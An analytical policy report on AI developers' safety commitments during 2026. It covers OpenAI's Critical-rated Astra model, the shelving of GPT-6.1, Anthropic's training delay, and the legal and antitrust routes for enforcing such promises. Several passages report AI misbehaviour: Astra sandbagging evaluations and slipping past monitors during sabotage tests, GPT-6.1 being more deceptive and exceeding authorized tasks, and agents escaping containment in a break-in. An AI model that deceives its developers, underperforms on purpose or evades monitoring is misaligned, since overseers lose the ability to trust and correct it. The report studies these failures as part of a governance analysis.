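Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, was the first model to test OpenAI's rules for its highest risk level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, without step-by-step human direction, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

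The framework has separate requirements for developing and releasing such a model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model, the safeguards must then sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

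On 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It reported on 18 August that a significant number of jobs were still paused, while some training and testing of Astra continued. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

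If Astra already had these abilities on 7 August, OpenAI continued to develop a Critical model while still building the protections. The company could argue that the duty to halt began on 1 September, when it made its formal finding, and that it had the safeguards in place by then, but the finding did not make Astra dangerous. Some of the development was probably necessary, since nobody can test safeguards on a model without running it. The framework should make an exception for such work, but it currently has none.

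OpenAI also had to specify a Critical standard. Its posts from 7 August to 3 September describe many protections, including isolated computers, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and alignment tests it must pass before staff can use it. None of these posts sets out a general standard that an outsider could compare the protections against. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

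The case for the release itself is stronger. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy targets in the surrounding computer systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

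However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The framework requires that if a Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI replies that these results came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the model's good behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring.

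OpenAI can therefore make a good case that it met the release requirement, but mainly because the framework lets the company decide what is sufficient. Its case that it met the requirement to halt development is much weaker, because its conduct complies only under a generous reading of when the duty began and what counts as specifying a standard.

Outsiders could check the capability better than the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab. In December the institute reported that Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported the Critical rating. The network had no active defenders, and the institute tested the model with its safeguards off. The result is good evidence that the threshold had been met, but it cannot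 show whether the safeguards were adequate.

The written threshold gave OpenAI a reason to announce a danger that customers might not have noticed, and the stricter controls followed immediately. These controls made the product less attractive at launch. OpenAI warned that the new checks could interrupt legitimate work, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

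### One model shelved and another released

OpenAI's decision on the next version is better evidence that developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

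By then OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so shelving it gave up sales without recovering that money. Managers applied an internal standard and accepted the result, although no public threshold set the score GPT-6.1 had to reach and no break-in at another company forced the decision. The decision also made some commercial sense, because customers who give an agent access to their email and files do not want one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

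OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed this line of models by weeks, although the decision had no fixed end date. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity, so the same requirements applied, and OpenAI again decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. Scores for both models on the same alignment tests would show whether the company had fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

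### Anthropic's limits on customers

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which Amodei publicly refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

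The Pentagon could verify this restraint directly because it was the party Anthropic had refused. The contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a larger threat because it could have affected sales to many other companies.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms two days after removing its general promise to pause. It had defended the removal by arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. Much the same argument could have been made against its military limits, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, but Anthropic kept them. One likely reason is that Anthropic would have been directly involved in the uses it objected to. Another is that losing the Pentagon's business would not have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, whereas a long pause might have.

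Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos cost it less. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. By November it was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 was generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in those fields had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

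The automated-research and biological-weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy do not cover this kind of cyber risk, so the restrictions were a matter of judgement. They gave defenders a head start and kept the most dangerous abilities from the general public. But Anthropic could still charge the organizations it admitted, and restricting access to a model may increase interest in it. By November the company could also sell most of the model's abilities to everyone else. The restrictions therefore limited sales, but they probably cost Anthropic much less than withholding the model completely would have.

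### The employees' letter and the September statements

Employees publicly asked for a slower pace before their chief executives did. More than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a Bloomberg headline collected by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. According to Lifland and colleagues, who quote the letter, the signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Doing so had little commercial cost, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down later and did not require either company to delay anything.

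On Saturday 12 September, leaders of four competing developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

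Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

The four statements set no dates or limits on speed, but Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and the company began doing so. Altman gave up something more valuable, a public offering in 2026. He said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision also spares OpenAI from explaining expensive delays to public shareholders, which may have made further restraint easier.

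David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, or a stunt before the midterm elections. This is a good test because it depends on what the companies do. By the end of November, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 and Anthropic had delayed a training run. Both decisions count against his suspicion, but neither company had accepted a lasting limit on how fast it develops AI.

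### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei's aims of using the extra time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its ...". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

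News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. Eadicicco describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Rojas and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describe a delay in training a single model. Rojas's quotation from Amodei supports the narrower account of a training delay. The difference matters because a company that only delays a training run can still release models it has already trained.

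No trigger required the delay. On 10 November, Anthropic had declared that its automated-research threshold was met, but this no longer obliged it to pause. Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic therefore did more than its written policy required, which would be unexpected if its motives were purely commercial. But the same managers can decide in January that they have done enough, and nobody outside the company knows what result would make them wait longer.

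METR's embedded evaluators could probably confirm from the company's records when the run begins, but they would also need to know when it was originally planned to begin. A company sets its own schedule, so it can announce a delay from a date that no outsider saw, or from one it would have missed anyway because chips arrived late. Planning documents from before the decision could rule this out.

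The staff moves in the announcement are harder to explain as a relabelled schedule. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many came from the teams that make its models more capable. These people are scarce and expensive, and moving them slows capabilities research, which a late start to one run may not do.

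Lotz reports that Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period will apply to each model that "advances the frontier", but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic is probably weighing the commercial cost of a longer wait while its rivals have no such rule.

### How much the delay cost and how much time it gained

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If the next model would raise that by 10% and the late start delays its release by the full six weeks, Anthropic will lose about $780 million in sales. It could lose much more if customers left for a rival's model in the meantime. But the company may recover some of the time, because researchers can use the six weeks to find better training methods before the run begins in January.

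That possibility also makes the delay less useful for safety. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of its 42 days, assuming that other research continues. The rest of the delay would be lost because the company keeps finding ways to make AI more capable while the run waits. Lifland thinks his estimate is slightly too low.

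Lifland's estimate is a good reason not to describe the delay as a significant slowdown in AI progress, but the delay could still be useful as a safety measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the model will be safer when it arrives, even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. An outsider could assess this by comparing the results of security tests from November and January.

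By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait could slow progress several times as much as the more publicized delay, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the company was worth about $1 trillion, that was an increase of $70 billion, about 90 times the estimated loss of sales. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. It still suggests that investors will not necessarily punish a short pause. Anthropic had completed its $81 billion share offering eleven days earlier, so a fall in the price would not have reduced the amount it raised.

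### Why the companies held back

Developers probably accepted these costs partly because they were concerned about the danger. OpenAI's new monitoring is expensive, and much of it applies to research that customers never see. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 because of the results of its own safety tests. A company that only wanted to look careful could have found cheaper measures. But concern alone does not explain why the delays lasted weeks rather than months.

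A shortage of computing power may have made pauses easier for both companies to accept, but it doesn't explain the details of their conduct well. It could explain a paused training run, since the company can use the same machines to serve customers, and OpenAI was so short of capacity in September that it stopped new signups for one of its plans. But a company short only of computing power would not add expensive monitoring, and it would gain nothing by moving staff from capabilities research to safety.

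Fear of regulation would explain the September statements well. They came less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they did not choose. OpenAI's pause began weeks before this political alarm, but it followed a break-in at another company, so fear of lawsuits could have contributed. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, the elections had made new restrictions more likely.

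The two companies' political requests help test this explanation. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only to escape regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to override the states, as OpenAI did in June.

Pressure from staff is hard to separate from concern about the danger, because researchers often know best what a model can do. Both companies endorsed the employees' letter, which suggests that managers at least wanted to appear to agree with their staff. By late November, several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks later. Internal surveys or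 resignation figures from before the decision would show whether managers feared losing people they could not replace.

The leading companies might also gain if everyone slowed down together, because a shared limit could preserve their lead and save them the cost of racing. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This motive explains why leaders would endorse a shared limit, but not why Anthropic would delay a run alone. It also fits the waiting period badly, because a rule for models that advance the frontier would restrict the leader most, while a company using AI to catch up could carry on as before. Musk's support is also ambiguous, because a developer that is behind could gain when those ahead of it slow down.

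The motives varied. Security explains much of OpenAI's summer pause, politics explains much of the September statements, and concern about the models' behaviour explains most of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1. In each case, though, the company could bear the loss. No developer is known to have lost its place near the frontier by delaying training or a release, which is the loss Anthropic cited when it removed its promise to pause. Anthropic could face a harder choice in January if its security or alignment work is unfinished and its rivals have moved ahead.

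## How law and coordination can make a commitment bind

If Anthropic starts its next training run in January without finishing its security work, no outsider will have a clear right to stop it. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have given some safety promises legal force. But the American laws mostly enforce whatever a developer has chosen to promise, and competition law makes it risky for developers to promise restraint to one another.

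### What the new laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must follow the frameworks they publish.

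New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

The EU's AI Act goes further by directly requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write and follow a framework, report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

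| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

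The Californian deadlines come from the compliance company Secure Privacy, and the penalty from the law firm Steptoe. That penalty is tiny compared with the cost of restraint. In the earlier example, the company with revenue of $50 billion lost about $580 million by delaying a model for six weeks, which is about 580 times California's maximum penalty. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, enough to deter it from skipping the delay if it thought it had more than a 39% chance of paying the full fine.

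SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar break-in could depend on whether the agents had deceived the company and how much danger the deception revealed.

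### The first accusations under SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the new requirements (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

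OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it says the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but the complaint is that it failed to publish them.

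Anyone can see whether a published report contains a risk tier, so the missing tiers are much easier to check than the adequacy of Astra's safeguards. But if a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

Enforcement also depends on which document the law covers. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework. If that document is not part of the framework SB 53 requires, California may be able to penalize OpenAI for a missing risk tier but not for continuing to develop Astra.

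### A framework its author can rewrite

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to [developers] to choose what the rules are." A developer can also change those rules later. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's approval, and the law does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

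Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Even if the law had covered that promise, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons, and it published both anyway. The law would have made a difference only if Anthropic had kept the promise in its framework and then broken it.

Making frameworks enforceable may discourage ambitious promises. A developer that promises to pause at a threshold risks a penalty if it continues, and it can avoid almost all of that risk by promising only to "consider" a pause. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting minimum standards, or by requiring a delay before any change that weakens a framework takes effect, while letting companies strengthen their frameworks immediately.

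The gap is smaller in Europe because the AI Act imposes the duty to reduce systemic risks. A company that deleted a safeguard from its framework would still have to show the Commission that its remaining measures were adequate. But officials have to interpret "adequate", so the protection depends on how much evidence they can get and how willing they are to act on it.

### When a broken public promise is illegal

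People outside a company usually cannot enforce its safety promises as a contract, because they gave nothing in return. Consumer-protection law offers another route if the company misled them. The easiest claim is about a false statement about the present, such as saying that staff monitor every test when they do not. A promise about the future is harder to enforce. If a company sincerely promised to pause and later announced that it had changed its mind, a plaintiff would have to show that the original promise was misleading, for example because the company presented it as permanent.

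California began testing this route in mid-November, when its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state still has to prove this. The complaint's heading cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so it could succeed even if the company had promised nothing.

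The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, much less than SB 53 does, but a court may find many violations. If it counted one for each of a million customers, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

Customers can sue too, but in California they generally have to show that the deception cost them money. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a judge let customers pursue a claim that Anthropic had misleadingly advertised how much they could use its more expensive plans. Customers who get less use than advertised have an obvious loss, but it would be much harder for them to show that they lost money because the company tested a model for two weeks instead of the promised six.

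The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes reports that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. Investigations matter even without a fine, because officials can demand the drafts and board papers that would show whether commercial pressure changed a safety decision.

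Securities law protects investors from false statements that would matter to someone buying shares, and it is especially strict about the prospectus for a public offering. If Anthropic had falsely told buyers in November that outside evaluators could see all its models, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue. But they would need to have lost money. If a company secretly skipped a safety test and made more money as a result, its shareholders might have no grounds to sue until something went wrong.

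### When competitors agree to slow down

Each developer fears that its rivals will carry on if it slows down. The obvious solution is for all of them to agree to slow down, but that could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers agreed to delay better engines, their customers would have a good case against them, and AI subscribers have made a similar argument.

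Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay of 12 September and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

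On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Relying on public statements and press reports, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

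The plaintiffs do not say that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their main difficulty is that the September statements set no dates or limits. Four executives can each say that AI should advance more slowly without agreeing to do anything, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though its value depends on what the companies discussed.

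Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the damages could be large. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million. A developer could therefore owe much more for agreeing with its rivals to slow down than it would under SB 53 for breaking its own framework.

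The EU doesn't offer a simple waiver either, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and the only comparable guidance on standards between competitors covers sustainability.

### Agreements on pace, standards and testing

Some kinds of cooperation are much safer under antitrust law than others:

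| Subject of the agreement | Example | Main antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Nobody starts a larger training run before July | It directly limits competition to build better products |
| Safety standards | Every model must pass the same security test before release | It may exclude smaller rivals or delay everyone more than safety requires |
| Shared testing | One institute tests every company's models | Competitors may learn one another's plans |

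Courts can condemn a bare agreement to restrict output without considering its benefits. For standards and joint testing, they usually weigh any harm to competition against the gains. However, a standard can also restrict output. A two-week security test is plainly a standard, but if competitors design a test to take six months so that nobody can release a model sooner, they have agreed to delay releases.

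Shared testing raises the fewest problems if an independent institute runs it and tells each company only its own results. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted government guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance and say whether it would challenge them. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. The Chamber chose the experts and does not say how many replied, so the survey is better evidence of the main arguments than of how common each view is.

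Another expert doubts that a court or agency could weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the argument. If the same reasoning applies to AI, guidance could protect joint testing and many standards, but probably not a direct agreement on pace.

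A joint trigger, in which each developer promises to pause if the others make the same promise, is one of the most useful commitments but also one of the legally riskiest. Each company can still delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did. A law that imposed the same trigger on all of them would avoid that risk because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

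Congress could also pass an exemption. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill would help one company warn others about an attack, but it would not let them agree to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

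### Who would enforce a shared limit

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and require pacing of the most capable models more generally. The last two principles would impose limits that developers did not write themselves, which SB 53 does not do.

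He had already been moving toward this position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Compensation would also come too late if the harm killed the people entitled to it.

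The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no enforcer. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says these include internal controls, internal and external audits, and supervision by the board. It adds that the White House was considering making the terms legally binding. For now they are only "morally binding", in the words of webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

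External audits would still be an improvement, since few outsiders now check whether developers follow their frameworks. The Accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, consumer-protection law would cover that kind of statement.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is international but vaguer. According to The Next Web, the companies promised to alert one another about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". A company could therefore decide that outside testing was not appropriate for its next model and still keep its promise. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

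### Objections to binding limits

**Legal triggers may become outdated quickly.** One of the Chamber's experts warns that technological change could make rules written by Congress obsolete, and prefers guidance because agencies can amend it more easily. SB 53 has this weakness because it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a better training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer.

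Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing the duty into the law and letting an agency update the numbers. California already requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year. Lifland and colleagues similarly suggest that the government measure AI capabilities and adjust its limits on computing as those capabilities change. But an agency under commercial or political pressure could loosen a number as easily as tighten it, so any such law should require the agency to publish its evidence and reasons.

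**Officials may favour some companies over others** if they can decide which models are safe enough to release. Lifland and colleagues concede that a limit based on assessed risk is less robust to government malice or incompetence than their simpler proposals. The concern is more than theoretical, because the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors after a dispute over military use.

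The largest developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company asking for restraint is winning.

Clear conditions, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its strictest duties, would protect most small competitors. Officials could still delay a decision that hurt one company more than another, which is a good reason to start with limits that require little judgement. But leaving the decision to developers would not remove favouritism, because each would be judging its own model.

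**Foreign rivals would not have to obey U.S. regulation.** ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. In September, two weeks before he signed the Accord, President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American research. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up. Nobody has established how much of their progress depends on American work. Amodei would also keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage while making AI much safer.

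For a longer slowdown, the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the two countries could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on testing before release would be harder, and agreeing on a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit either country's development, but a government that learns about its rival's accidents may more readily believe that the rival also has a reason to slow down.
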